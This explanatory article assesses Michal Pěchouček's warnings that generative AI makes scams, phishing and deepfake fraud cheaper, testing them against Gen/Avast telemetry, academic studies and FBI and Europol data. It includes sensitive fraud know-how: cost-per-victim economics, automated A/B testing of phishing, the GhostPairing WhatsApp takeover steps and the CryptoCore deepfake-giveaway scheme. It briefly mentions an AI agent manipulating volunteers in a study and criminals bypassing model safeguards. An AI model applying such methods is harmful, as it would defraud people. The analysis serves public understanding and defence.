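# Michal Pěchouček's warnings about AI-enabled scams, deepfakes and cybercrime

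## Who is Michal Pěchouček, and why does he think AI makes deception cheaper?

Michal Pěchouček is a Czech computer scientist and, since February 2026, rector of the Czech Technical University in Prague. He was previously chief technology officer of the antivirus company Avast and then of Gen, the company formed when Avast merged with the American firm NortonLifeLock in 2022. While in that job, he began to argue publicly that generative AI, which produces text, images and sound, would help criminals mainly by making lies cheap to produce, easy to tailor to one person and easy to repeat.

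Pěchouček uses the term "cognitive attack" for a crime that works by deceiving or manipulating a person rather than by breaking into a device. Security professionals usually call this social engineering, meaning any trick that gets people to give up money, data or access. Phishing is social engineering through a message or website that poses as a trusted source to steal passwords, data or money. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or partner to get an employee to send money or data. These methods are all older than large language models, the technology that worried Pěchouček. A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can write fluent messages in many languages. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on one.

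### An academic in the security business

Pěchouček has spent most of his working life at the university he now runs, where he founded the Artificial Intelligence Center in 2000 or 2001, depending on the account. In 2005 he and his doctoral students began applying machine learning to computer security. In CXOTalk's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2023), an online interview with Michael Krigsman, he recalled that it was "very difficult to sell" the idea to security specialists at the time. Lamb-Hall (2021), in *Meet the “Modern CTO” Michal Pechoucek*, traces the work to his realisation that his team could find anomalies in network traffic by treating it much as AI researchers treat images. The work led to a start-up, Cognitive Security, which Cisco bought in 2013. The company detected unusual behaviour by machines, and his interest in how people are deceived came later.

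Ondřej Vlček, Avast's incoming chief executive, recruited Pěchouček as chief technology officer from September 1, 2019. Under the terms described in the Czech Technical University's *Michal Pěchouček to become the CTO of Avast*, he kept his professorship and continued to run the AI centre, and Avast continued to fund a joint laboratory there. He stayed through the merger and reportedly left in 2024; an interview in the Czech magazine E15, which the Czech Technical University (2026) republished in July, gives the date as "the year before last". The university's senate elected him rector in October 2025, and his four-year term began on February 1, 2026 (Czech Technical University, 2026). The university has about 18,000 students, according to CzechTrade's *Czech AI Expert Elected as Rector of Czech Technical University* (2025). Gen's author page, *Michal Pechoucek*, still listed him as Chief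 Technology Officer in August 2026.

Gen sells protection against the threats Pěchouček described while he worked there. Its Avast brand gives away a basic product and charges for more, so a free tool also helps it find customers. The year after Pěchouček left, Lockwood (2025), in *Why AI scam protection is more important than ever*, recommended Avast's free Scam Guardian on the company blog, citing a figure from Gen's own threat report. Pěchouček also has other ties to the cybersecurity business. In 2023 he was a venture partner at Evolution Equity Partners, a cybersecurity investment firm, and Hronová (2026), in *Průša, Kijonková, Vlček a další. Pěchouček ulovil byznysové špičky*, lists Vlček as a member of the industry council Pěchouček has set up as rector.

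This is a good reason to want outside figures alongside the company's, but it matters less for his reasoning, which readers can check without trusting anyone's data. He was also warning about manipulation before ChatGPT made it a selling point, though he already worked for Avast. In October 2019, a month after joining, he told the company's blog that "the biggest threat and the biggest opportunity for cybersecurity is AI". He described the threat as algorithms that shut people into echo chambers and leave them easier to manipulate.

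### The argument of March 2023

Pěchouček made his case most fully in the CXOTalk interview, a little over three months after ChatGPT's release. He said that for thirty years attackers had written malicious software for computers, networks and operating systems. The companies that sold those products were responsible for making them safe, and consumers simply used them. Now, he said, the weak point was how people think and what they do with the messages they receive. People could also spread an attack, for example when someone's hijacked account sends the next fraudulent message. He said attacks on people made up 70 percent of Avast's telemetry, the data that a security company's software sends back about what it detected and blocked on customers' devices.

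A successful cognitive attack, in his account, needs three ingredients:

- data about the victim, such as what they like, read, post and visit, so that the message can be personal;
- a stolen identity to send it from, because people open attachments from a friend that they would not open from a stranger;
- text that the victim will take for a legitimate message and act on.

Language models supply the believable text. Before them, a criminal who wanted a persuasive letter in good Czech had to find someone to write it, and pay that person again for each new letter. Pěchouček called the models "the ideal tool for an explosion of the cognitive attacks", but thought they gave little help to people writing malicious software.

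*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which phishing emails were sent to 101 volunteers, recruited mostly around universities and told to expect targeted marketing. A generic scam email got 12 percent of its recipients to click. Emails by human experts got 54 percent, as did emails that an AI tool researched and wrote without help. The groups had only about 25 people each, so the tie is approximate, and results from students interested in research offers may not hold for the general public. The tool searched the web for each person and produced an accurate and useful profile in 88 percent of cases. Pěchouček had treated data about the victim as something the attacker must collect, but a language model can also collect it for people with a public profile.

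Heiding and colleagues had to send their messages from a made-up domain instead of using a stolen identity, and recipients named the sender as suspicious more often than anything else. That fits fairly well with Pěchouček's point about messages from friends. A second-channel check guards against stolen identities by confirming a request another way, such as calling back on a number already known.

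Pěchouček also worried that AI could automate the way scammers improve their messages. Online marketers routinely use A/B testing, in which they send two versions of a message to similar groups, count the responses, keep the better version and vary it again. Pěchouček said that phishing gangs already worked like this by hand, writing an email, gathering data on how well it had done and changing their approach. A tracker in the email or the browser can report the result, and a language model can write the next version. A method like reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to favor those that earn a reward (here, a click or a payment), could link these steps so that the cycle runs without a person.

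He described this as a fear about the future. Krigsman thought he had already seen a manual version. He kept getting messages from people who appeared to be accomplished women, and noticed that the senders would change only one feature at a time, such as ethnicity or tone. One person's experience proves little, but automating this kind of testing doesn't require unusual engineering. The tool that Heiding and colleagues built gives each recipient a unique link, logs who clicks, and can use the results to revise its prompts and templates.

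### Faces, voices and the attacker's budget

A deepfake is audio, images or video that AI has made or altered to show someone saying or doing something they did not. Voice cloning is the audio form. Pěchouček, listed fourth of five authors, discussed deepfakes in *The AI Revolution of Good and Bad*, a Gen white paper by Somol, Salat and colleagues. The paper has no publication date, but its copyright line is from 2024 and most of its cases are from 2023.

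They wrote that one image of a victim and about 30 seconds of audio were enough to generate a deepfake video. They cite no test for this and do not say how convincing the result would be. They compare AI with Photoshop, which had made photographs easy to fake two decades earlier. In their view, AI sharply reduced the skill required and let forgers tailor content to each victim on a larger scale. They described business email compromise progressing from emails to video calls, in which the attacker appears as an avatar of the executive built from public pictures and clips. Of the three ingredients, a deepfake can stand in for the stolen identity, in which case the criminal no longer needs the executive's password.

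Somol and colleagues also mention fakes of celebrities such as Taylor Swift, which scammers spread mainly through social media. Criminals' use of online advertising to deliver scams or malicious software is called malvertising. One proposed remedy for forged media is content provenance, signed data attached to a file that records where the file came from and how it was edited. In their white paper, Somol and colleagues also give figures that help readers keep the danger in proportion. They put pornography at 98 percent of deepfake videos online, and deepfake images at only about 3 percent of identity fraud in 2023.

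The white paper also says that criminals had so far made little use of powerful but expensive AI, because there is no need for it "as long as cheaper technologies prove sufficient for attacks". This claim is about automating malicious software, for which the dark web had long offered ready-made kits. The paper calls the situation temporary, since simple methods would stop working as devices became better protected. On scams it says nearly the opposite, that generative AI had already made social engineering "more accessible and dangerous than ever before".

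The two judgements are compatible. Malicious software was already cheap to produce before language models arrived, but fluent, personal writing still took a person's time, which AI could save. The rule that criminals buy AI only when it improves on what they already have should also apply to scams, so whether they buy it depends on what a scam costs.

### The cost of one victim

As a hypothetical example, suppose that one scam message in 200 succeeds and that a message written by a person costs $5. The criminal then spends $1,000 on messages for each victim. If AI cuts the cost of a message to $0.05, the cost per victim falls to $10.

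Messages are not the whole cost, however. Somebody has to answer the victim's questions, keep up the story, receive the money and move it out of reach of the bank and the police. Put that at $200 of human work per victim, again an invented figure. The formula is then:

cost per victim = (price of one message ÷ share of messages that succeed) + human work per victim

| Invented example | Written by hand | Written by AI |
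|---|---|---|
| Price of one message | $5 | $0.05 |
| 200 messages | $1,000 | $10 |
| Human work per victim | $200 | $200 |
| Total per victim | $1,200 | $210 |

AI cuts the cost of the text by a factor of 100, but the cost of the whole crime by a factor of less than six. Human work was a sixth of the total cost before and is now about 95 percent of it. Making the messages free would save only another $10, because AI text alone does not reduce the cost of the human work.

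Still, the lower cost makes it profitable to rob people who were once not worth targeting. If the average victim loses $500, a gang that writes by hand and spends $1,200 per victim loses $700 each time, while a gang that uses AI and spends $210 makes $290. Public wariness also hurts the gang with AI less. If the success rate halves to one in 400, the cost per victim rises by $1,000 for the gang that writes by hand and by $10 for the gang that uses AI.

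The testing loop depends on the same prices. Suppose the criminal wants to know whether a new version of the message doubles the success rate, from one in 200 to one in 100. At the usual 5 percent significance and 80 percent power, he needs about 4,700 messages of each version, or 9,400 in all. The test would cost $47,000 at $5 per message and $470 at five cents. Counting clicks instead of payments would cost even less, because clicks are far more common, but a message that gets more clicks may not bring in more money. So the automated learning Pěchouček feared more or less requires cheap text.

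The measured figures for messages are close to the invented ones, but there are no measured figures for the rest. When Heiding and colleagues did their tool's work by hand, it took them about 34 minutes per target. At the wages in their economic model, that costs roughly $19 in the United States and $3 in Russia. The AI version cost about four cents, plus a cent for the web domains that keep such mail out of spam filters. They concluded that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when it targets large audiences.

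That conclusion rests on two uncertain assumptions. Nobody had a good estimate of how often a click leads to a payment, so they used conversion rates from legitimate marketing, between 0.6 and 7.9 percent. They also left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, which they acknowledge probably makes their profit estimates too high. They assume that a successful phish brings in $136. If each one also required $200 of human work, every campaign in their model would lose money, whoever wrote the emails. That figure is surely too high for a thief who only collects passwords and sells them, but it may be far too low for a scam that takes weeks of conversation.

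Developing the tool also costs money, about $16,000 of an engineer's time by Heiding and colleagues' estimate. At their middle conversion rate and Russian wages, an attacker would have to target some 10,000 people before the scam paid better than an ordinary job. This favours organised groups over lone amateurs, at least until someone sells the tool ready-made.

### Romance and investment scams

In a romance scam, the criminal poses as a suitor or friend and builds trust before asking for money. Criminals increasingly ask the victim to invest in a fraudulent cryptocurrency platform, which combines the romance scam with the investment scam. The opening message takes little effort, and most of the work is in the long conversation that follows. Pěchouček's argument therefore applies more strongly to these crimes than to the phishing example, because a language model can do some of that work.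 He had expected cognitive attacks to shift from prompting a single click to manipulating victims over a long period.

The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* describes staffing as the former limit on how many victims a scam network could work at once. A trained person had to hold each conversation in the victim's language, over weeks. According to the article, generative AI removed that limit. The evidence comes from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Operations with visible links to sellers of AI tools took in $3.2 million on average, compared with $719,000 for the others, and handled 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89.

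These figures show a correlation, and a rich gang is more likely to buy AI tools. The operations using AI received nine times as many transfers but only four and a half times as much money. If both kinds of operation ran for similar periods, those using AI took about half as much per transfer, which looks more like the result of reaching more people than of lying better. INTERPOL (2026) states that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. That ratio is the same as Chainalysis's, so it may not be an independent measurement, and Chainalysis measured revenue, not profit.

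Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who have worked inside scam compounds in Southeast Asia, many of them victims of trafficking, for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff only contacted targets and won their trust, by text and from scripts. Language models could in principle take over this work. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onward reported using ChatGPT daily at work to polish their tone, translate, and draft replies from the chat history.

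Compound operators said they had not handed the conversations over to AI because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for the models. The white paper's rule about malicious software thus applies to scams too, which counts against the idea that staffing no longer limited them. By then, AI had let the same workers write better and in more languages. A few compounds were testing a system in which one worker uses AI to chat with several victims at once. Gressel and colleagues expect the conversations to become fully automated as model prices fall and police raids make compounds riskier to run.

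They also tested whether AI could do the job. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, unaware that one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded ten volunteers (46 percent) and the human partners persuaded four (18 percent). The human partners were university staff with six hours' training, and they recommended a different app from the agent's, so the result doesn't show that AI beats an experienced scammer. But the agent did well enough to suggest that quality no longer prevents scammers from using AI for this work.

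Humans still handle the theft itself. Once a target trusts the worker, senior specialists take over. They persuade the target to make large payments, fake the transactions on the investment platform and launder the proceeds. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that this stage was too critical to delegate to a machine, since one mistake could waste weeks of preparation.

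## What do the Avast and Gen threat reports show?

In March 2023, Pěchouček said that attacks on people made up 70 percent of Avast's telemetry. Avast also summarised this kind of data in public threat reports, which it published quarterly under its own name up to the first quarter of 2024. Gen then replaced them with a new series, beginning with the *Q2 2024 Threat Report* (2024).

Pěchouček was still technology chief when the 2023 reports came out. The 2024 reports came out around the time he left, and the company produced all the 2025 and 2026 figures afterward. Jakub Křoustek, who directed malware research, signed the forewords in early 2024 and early 2025.

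### How the company counts

The reports count what Avast's and Gen's software blocked on customers' computers and phones. Gen's *Avast Q1/2024 threat report* (2024) defines a blocked attack as a unique combination of a protected user and a threat identifier within a given period. A customer who opens the same scam page ten times in that period should therefore count once. The report's "risk ratio" is the number of users attacked in a country in a month divided by the number of active users there, averaged over the period. For the first quarter of 2025, Gen (2025) put the global ratio at 24.53 percent, so in an average month the software blocked something for about one customer in four.

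Both measures count attempts that the software stopped. They don't measure how many of those customers would otherwise have paid, or how much. The software also has little to block when a scam takes place through a phone call, a video meeting with a fake executive or weeks of friendly chat. By Pěchouček's reasoning, AI should help criminals a great deal with these scams.

Changes in the total are hard to interpret too. Avast (2024) said it blocked a record 10 billion attacks in 2023, 49 percent more than the year before. When the quarterly total fell in early 2025, Křoustek attributed the fall mainly to criminals moving from mass campaigns to more tailored attacks. He may be right, but the total would also fall if criminals attacked less, or if more of their attacks got past the software.

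### From 70 to over 90 percent

Avast (2023) reported that scams, phishing and malvertising made up over 75 percent of desktop detections from April to June 2023. For the first quarter of 2024, it put the three categories at 87 percent on desktops and 90 percent on mobile devices. The press release, *Deepfakes, AI-Manipulated Audio, and Hijacked Social Media Surge in 2024* (2024), simplified this to a headline claim that nearly 90 percent of threats relied on "human manipulation". In its report on the last quarter of 2025, Gen (2026) said social engineering made up over 90 percent of all the attacks it blocked that year.

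Some of this rise is probably real. In early 2024, scams increased by 23 percent on desktops and 61 percent on mobile devices. But the analysts had only recently begun to include web threats in the mobile data, which would have raised the share of scams and phishing even if criminals had done nothing new.

The share of attacks that rely on deception also rises when other attacks decline. For example, if 75 of every 100 blocked attacks are attempts to deceive someone and the other 25 fall to 11, the share of deception rises from 75 to 87 percent without any additional scams. Something like this was happening on a small scale, as the risk from software that secretly mines cryptocurrency on other people's computers fell by 28 percent in the first quarter of 2024.

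Malvertising is hard to count as deception because an advertisement may lead either to a fake shop, which has to persuade someone, or to malicious software. In its report on the first half of 2026, Gen (2026) listed the categories separately, with scams at almost 46 percent of detections and malvertising at almost 30 percent. Together they make up about 76 percent, but this total excludes phishing, so comparing it with the "over 90" percent for 2025 doesn't show that deception declined.

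None of these percentages measures the use of AI. Pěchouček cited his 70 percent figure too soon after ChatGPT's launch for language models to explain much of it. In its release on the second quarter of 2023, Avast mentioned AI only as an indicator of future trends on mobile phones.

Gen (2025) counted AI use more directly in the third quarter of 2025, reporting about 580 new scam sites a day made with AI website builders and 190,000 users protected from them. According to *Even the Best IT Expert Will Click the Wrong Link Eventually* (Juzová, 2026), Gen's threat intelligence director, Michal Salát, explained at a Czech security event in July 2026 that a single instruction to an AI tool could now produce a copy of a bank's website, work that experienced developers used to do. But in early 2025, Gen's analysts had described criminals making phishing pages with drag-and-drop services such as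 Weebly and Wix, which are often free and require no coding, so for simple pages, at least, AI was improving on a method that was already cheap.

### CryptoCore

Gen has better evidence about money where its researchers could follow payments. They did this with CryptoCore, their name for the criminals behind a long run of fake cryptocurrency giveaways. *CryptoCore*, by the Gen malware researcher Chlumecký, gives the most detailed account of the scheme.

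The criminals first take over a YouTube channel with a large following, usually by sending its owner a phishing email or malicious software that steals the login. They hide the owner's videos and rename the channel after a company such as SpaceX or MicroStrategy. On the day of a big event, they stream official footage of a famous person, with AI-altered speech matched to the lips. A QR code in the video leads to a website where the criminals promise to send back double any cryptocurrency the viewer sends. The site displays a list of invented transactions and offers "technical support" by chat. After a few hours, the criminals try to restore the channel so the owner won't notice and they can use it again.

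Over six months in 2024, Chlumecký found about 1,200 cryptocurrency wallets with a turnover of about $5.4 million. The campaign around SpaceX's test flight that June used nearly 50 hijacked channels and brought in $1.413 million through 500 transactions, or about $2,800 each. In the first quarter of 2025, the criminals used deepfakes of Donald Trump and Elon Musk around Trump's inauguration. Gen estimated that quarter's profits at $3.8 million from 2,200 transactions. Gen's *Combatting Online Scams in the EU* (2025) gives $10.8 million for that quarter and the previous one combined, which implies about $7 million for the last quarter of 2024.

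These figures record money that moved, so they are closer to a measure of harm than any count of blocked pages. But Chlumecký warned that the wallet figures were "not exact", partly because some large payments were probably transfers between the scammers' own wallets. The researchers also counted only wallets they had found, so the true total could be higher or lower. Gen left out Chlumecký's warning when it used the $10.8 million in its EU paper, where it argued for security companies to have a role in anti-fraud policy.

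CryptoCore may not be a single group. Chlumecký named it after the framework behind the fake websites, whose developers advertise it on hacker forums and will set it up for about $100. Criminals can buy deepfake videos and stolen channels in a similar way. In Heiding and colleagues' estimates, the cost of building a tool favours organised gangs, but that cost matters much less to someone who can buy the parts.

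It is also unclear how much of the money the deepfakes brought in. Scammers were already using Musk's name and likeness on hijacked Twitter accounts in 2018, and they have used hijacked YouTube channels for cryptocurrency scams since at least 2019. A channel with a million subscribers and a place near the top of the search results would attract victims even with a cruder video. Measuring the deepfakes' effect would require comparing similar giveaways with and without them.

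### Investment advertisements and deepfake video

Other scammers invent their experts. Gen's EU paper describes "Thomas Harris", an entirely AI-generated YouTube influencer who guided viewers through installing malicious trading applications. In a related scheme, more than 15 AI-generated or deepfake personas told people how to double their cryptocurrency investments. Gen's researchers later concluded that the script, the promise and the pressure in such videos often do more than the face to persuade viewers. Some of the scams replace the audio in real footage.

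Paid advertising helps these offers reach people. Gen analysed 14.57 million advertisements on Meta's platforms in the EU and the UK over 23 days, and classed 4.51 million of them, or 31 percent, as scam-related. That count covers all scams, not just deepfakes or investment offers. The scam advertisements had about 304 million of the 10.76 billion total views, or less than 3 percent. Each was seen about 67 times on average, compared with roughly 1,000 for the others, which fits Gen's description of disposable accounts and short-lived campaigns. A person scrolling through Facebook would therefore see scam advertisements far less often than "nearly one in three ads" suggests.

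Gen first counted deepfake scams directly in the last quarter of 2025, when its software detected 159,378 "unique deepfake scam video instances". A video counted only if it combined manipulated media with signs of a scam, such as a request for money. The detector, which Gen had added in the second half of that year, ran only on Windows PCs where the feature was active, so it missed everything people watched on their phones. Gen did not publish a rate per user, and the raw number can't show whether deepfake scams were becoming more common.

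In the same quarter, Gen blocked 1.43 billion attacks of all kinds, about 9,000 for every deepfake it detected. This comparison understates how common deepfakes were, because far fewer devices had the new detector. Still, it is a reason not to read "90 percent social engineering" as "90 percent AI".

YouTube accounted for 64.8 percent of the blocked videos and Facebook for 11.1 percent. Gen thought this probably reflected where its customers spend their time watching videos on PCs. Most of the blocked videos were ordinary-looking clips, often with a cloned or heavily edited voice. Gen has a commercial reason to publicise the count, which it repeated in *Avast Expands Scam Guardian Globally and Launches Deepfake Guard* (2026) when announcing a deepfake detector for Avast's premium customers. The detector analysed only English-language video, so it could not help Czech customers identify fakes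 in Czech.

By the first half of 2026, Gen's customers had come across tens of millions of videos with signs of AI. The company classed an average of about 3.2 percent a month as scams. That is still a large number of scams, but nearly all the AI videos customers came across were not scams.

### Romance scams

Gen blocked over 17 million dating-scam attacks in the last quarter of 2025, over 19 percent more than a year earlier. It counts an attack as a dating scam only when the page or message clearly has a romantic pretext. If the conversation has moved to a fake investment site, Gen counts the block in another category, so the figure understates how many frauds begin with romance.

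The 17 million figure may also include many cases that bear little resemblance to the long courtships in Gressel and colleagues' interviews. In early 2024, Avast's analysts traced much of the dating-scam traffic to advertising on pornographic websites, where pop-ups and redirects sent visitors to fake dating pages. Blocking such a page protects someone before a scammer has spent weeks winning their trust, so the figure can't be used to tell whether AI has begun to take over the conversations.

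### Czechia

Avast's report on the first quarter of 2024 has the most detailed figures for Czechia, Pěchouček's home country. Dating scams were especially common in Central Europe that quarter. The Czech risk ratio for these scams was 3.94 percent, or about one active user in 25 in an average month, compared with 5.06 percent in Hungary and 4.72 percent in Slovakia. The Czech risk from software that steals passwords and other data rose 14 percent after an email campaign, while the global risk fell 8 percent. Czechia was one of four countries where the ransomware risk more than doubled from the previous quarter.

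Gen reported that in the first half of 2026, criminals sent Czech, Slovak and Polish recipients emails about shipments, invoices and scanned documents. Some came from hijacked company mailboxes. The attachments installed software that intercepted online banking sessions. The hijacked mailboxes support Pěchouček's point about stolen identities, but the emails offer less support for his point about language models. One message was a single sentence saying that a scanned copy of the shipment was attached, which a criminal could easily write without AI.

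At the July 2026 event, which Gen helped to organise, the Czech insurer Kooperativa said it had recorded 23,406 security incidents in 2025, more than four times as many as in 2024. Juzová attributes the growth to automated and AI-driven attacks, but the incident count doesn't show how much each contributed, and employees' click rate in phishing tests had stayed stable.

### The newest figures

Gen moved to half-yearly reports in 2026 and published the first on July 15. It compares the first half of 2026 with the second half of 2025.

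| Type of scam | Attacks blocked | Change | Behind the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake online shops | 114.2 million | +109% | One large variant made up over 10 million |
| Fake technical support | 20.3 million | +61.6% | A new web filter explains part of the rise |
| Fake tutorials and security checks | 5.26 million | +193% | Two campaigns made up over 416,000 |
| Government impersonation | Almost 1 million | +387% | One campaign made up most of the blocks |
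| Family impersonation | No total given | +454% | One text-message campaign made up 39% |

The increase in fake shops is hard to dismiss, because the earlier half-year included Christmas and Gen (2026) had blocked over 45 million fake-shop attacks in the last quarter of that period alone. The increase in government impersonation is less convincing, because it would have been less than 150 percent without the one dominant campaign, and 81 percent of the blocks were in the United States. In its press release, Gen (2026) presented the 387 percent increase as evidence that criminals were increasingly exploiting trust in public institutions, but did not mention the campaign.

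Some family scams, in which a message or call appears to come from a relative in trouble, involved voice cloning, but Gen's analysts wrote that AI "does not replace the social engineering, it improves the packaging". This is a more modest claim than Pěchouček's "explosion", although he too was describing old tricks that had become cheaper.

### Methods and places

Telemetry is better at showing when a campaign starts and which route it takes. CryptoCore detections peaked on March 14, 2024, the day of a SpaceX test flight. Gen's detections of Rhadamanthys, a password-stealing program, fell sharply after police disrupted its servers in November 2025 and stayed low for the rest of the quarter. Abrupt changes at a known date are much easier to explain than a percentage that rises gradually over three years.

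The routes differ by type of scam. Facebook accounted for 78 percent of the scams that Gen blocked on desktops after a click on social media in late 2025, and YouTube for nearly 18 percent, but YouTube led for deepfake videos. In August 2026, Gen (2026) launched the Fearless Planet Index, a website that lists the most prominent threats in each country and shows whether they have risen or fallen since the previous day. It could give people useful warning of a local campaign, though it has the same gaps as the telemetry behind it.

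In late 2025, Gen's researchers described how an attack on WhatsApp accounts, which they named GhostPairing, works. The victim gets a message from a friend's account about a photo, follows the link to an imitation Facebook page and enters a phone number. The page passes the number to WhatsApp's real system for linking a second device, then shows the victim the resulting code and asks them to enter it in the app. Entering the code gives the attacker's browser access to the account, so the attacker can read the victim's chats and send the same message to all their contacts. The attack works without AI and is very similar to what Pěchouček described in 2023, in which one hijacked account sends the next fraudulent message.

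## How have his predictions fared?

At the end of 2023, Gen published *Cybersecurity predictions for 2024* under the name of its technology chief, Pěchouček. He expected "frequent, highly individualized attacks" and wrote that criminals would imitate executives with deepfakes, spread AI-made scams through social media and misuse text-to-video tools. He also expected fake "GPT" apps, new criminal language models and more inventive extortion, possibly with falsified images.

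He gave no numbers or probabilities for these forecasts. His wording is firm for business fraud ("we will witness") and tentative for falsified images ("could include"), and several times he predicted only an increase in something that already existed.

The forecasts weren't Pěchouček's alone, either. On December 13, 2023, Avast's blog published much of the same text under Corrons's name. *Small business cybersecurity predictions for 2024 from Avast threat researchers* (Corrons, 2023) credited the work to the company's researchers and omitted the social media forecast. The forecasts' successes and failures therefore reflect on Gen's research team as much as on Pěchouček.

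The company had also predicted more deception before. In a release a week after ChatGPT came out, Avast (2022) expected scammers to play on people's economic fears and to hijack social media accounts to deceive the owners' friends. The release doesn't mention AI, so a rise in fraud in 2024 is weak evidence that Pěchouček was right about AI in particular.

### Deepfaked executives

Pěchouček predicted that criminals would use deepfakes of executives or business partners to defraud companies, especially when employees had to decide quickly. One large, confirmed theft in 2024 would show that the method worked. He also expected a "significant evolution" in business email compromise, which would require deepfakes to account for a noticeable share of the losses.

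On January 29, 2024, less than seven weeks after Corrons's post, Hong Kong police received a report that a company had lost HK$200 million (about $26 million) in 15 transfers, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). The victim was Arup, a British engineering firm. An employee in its Hong Kong finance department received a phishing message and joined a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues, all of them deepfakes. Fortune (2024) reported that the employee was suspicious but put the doubts aside and sent the money. The city's police had not seen a fake video conference used in such a fraud before, according to the South China Morning Post.

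The case came so soon that the criminals may well have been preparing it before the forecast appeared. Voice-imitation fraud also predated the forecast. Šlerka (2026), in *When Your Clone Calls*, cites a 2019 case in which a caller posing as the head of a German parent company ordered a British energy firm to transfer €220,000. The Arup case was new in that the criminals faked a whole meeting of colleagues, using publicly available videos. Šlerka also mentions a failed attempt in Czechia against the retailer GymBeam.

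The effect on business fraud as a whole is much harder to see. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), based on victims' reports to its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), puts losses from business email compromise at $3.05 billion. Cases involving AI made up $30 million of that, or 1 percent, and 135 of the 24,768 complaints. Arup's loss in a single fraud was about 85 percent as large as that $30 million. The average loss in the AI cases was about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for business email compromise overall. Criminals may save deepfakes for bigger thefts, or companies that lose more may investigate more thoroughly and be more likely to discover the use of AI.

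### Social media, video and voice

Pěchouček predicted that AI-made scams would spread through people's social media feeds, and that criminals would use the personal data that platforms had collected to tailor those scams to each person.

The first part has held up well. Europol's *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2026* finds that cryptocurrency investment fraud now happens mostly on very large online platforms, where criminals buy advertising. The FBI describes fake investment clubs that attract victims with AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities and executives. Investment fraud made up $632 million of the $893 million in losses that the FBI linked to AI in 2025.

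There is less evidence that criminals tailor scams to individuals. Platforms let any advertiser choose an audience by age, place or interests, so a criminal can reach likely victims while showing them all the same video. Europol reports that generative AI helps fraudsters personalise their stories, but gives no figure for how often they do it. Some of these scams also worked without AI. Gen Digital's *Insights into the AI-based cyberthreats landscape* (August 2023) describes a YouTube scam that used real footage of Elon Musk, with no deepfake or voice-over.

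Pěchouček predicted that criminals would misuse text-to-video for scams and disinformation, and that the results would become harder to recognise. In the same text, he listed only benefits of text-to-voice, such as better customer service and help for people with poor sight. Cloned voices and altered faces have since featured in much of the reported harm. In July 2025, Sharon Brightwell, an American, handed over $15,000 after hearing what sounded like her daughter crying on the phone about a car accident. In October 2024, Hong Kong police broke up a group of 27 people who had used deepfakes on dating platforms to steal $46 million.

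In an interview with Šlerka, Kamil Malinka of Brno University of Technology explains why a voice scam needs so little AI. The criminals prepare a short emotional recording in the relative's voice, and then someone posing as a lawyer or police officer can handle the rest of the conversation in an ordinary human voice. Malinka also supports Pěchouček's forecast that fakes would become harder to recognise. He estimates that people could identify 70 to 80 percent of deepfakes four years before the interview, and says that people who don't know they are being tested now notice almost none.

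### Fake apps, criminal models and extortion

The forecast about fake "GPT" apps mostly described what was already happening. Gen Digital's August 2023 paper shows an Android app called "Open Chat GBT" and a copied browser extension that stole Facebook logins. It also discusses WormGPT, a language model that criminals could use without safety restrictions. The forecast would count as a success only if more of these apps and new models of the same kind appeared.

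New AI models built for crime did appear. Europol calls the dark web "an important hub" for them and says criminals improve the models' output by supplying malware samples and fraud guides. But it also reports that fraudsters often use public models whose safeguards they have bypassed, so the specially built ones may matter less than they sound. An increase in fake apps is harder to confirm because the FBI's list of crime types has no category for them.

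Pěchouček was right about a surge in extortion in 2024, at least among older Americans, but there is little sign that fake images caused it. Extortion complaints to the FBI from people aged 60 and over rose from 5,396 in 2023 to 12,618 in 2024, then fell to 9,111 in 2025. Losses rose only from $23 million to $25 million between 2023 and 2024, which would fit a wave of threatening emails that most people ignored. The FBI has warned of criminals who alter photographs to make it look as if they have kidnapped someone, but only about 2 percent of extortion complaints in 2025 mentioned AI.

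### How much fraud needs AI?

The FBI's 2025 figures are the broadest available on AI and reported fraud losses.

| Type of crime | Reported losses, 2025 | Losses linked to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and fake-relative scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
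| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| Extortion | $122 million | $3 million | 2.4% |
| All complaints | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

The FBI first separated out AI-linked losses in 2025, as PPC Land notes, so there is no matching figure for 2024, the year of the forecasts. Which losses count as AI-linked also depends on what victims report. A victim who reads a fluent message can't tell whether a language model wrote it, and one who suspects a deepfake may be wrong. The FBI takes the gap between AI-linked and total investment losses as evidence that many victims don't realise AI was involved. That is plausible, but there would also be a gap if most of the criminals hadn't used AI.

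Sceptics can point out that losses reported to the FBI were already growing quickly before ChatGPT. The losses grew by 64 percent in 2021 and 49 percent in 2022, but by between 21 and 33 percent in each of the next three years. AI may still have contributed, since the dollar increases in 2024 and 2025 were the largest of the five years.

In Czechia, recorded cyber offences jumped even earlier, from 9,518 in 2021 to 18,554 in 2022, according to a chart by Policie ČR, the national police. Nearly all of that rise came before ChatGPT's release. Policie ČR's *Zpráva SKPV za rok 2025* counts 21,137 offences for 2025, which is 14 percent more than in 2024 but also only 14 percent more than in 2022. Changes in how police record these offences could explain some of the 2022 jump.

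Bank data suggest that the police record only some of the fraud. Šedová (2026), in *Cyber fraud in the Czech Republic has become significantly more expensive*, cites the Czech Banking Association's count of 23,869 successful attacks on customers in the first quarter of 2026, more than the police recorded in the whole of 2025. The number of attacks had risen by only 4 percent in a year, while losses more than doubled, from CZK 365 million to CZK 799 million. Cheaper scam messages should mainly increase the number of victims, but most of the rise in losses came from criminals taking more from each victim.

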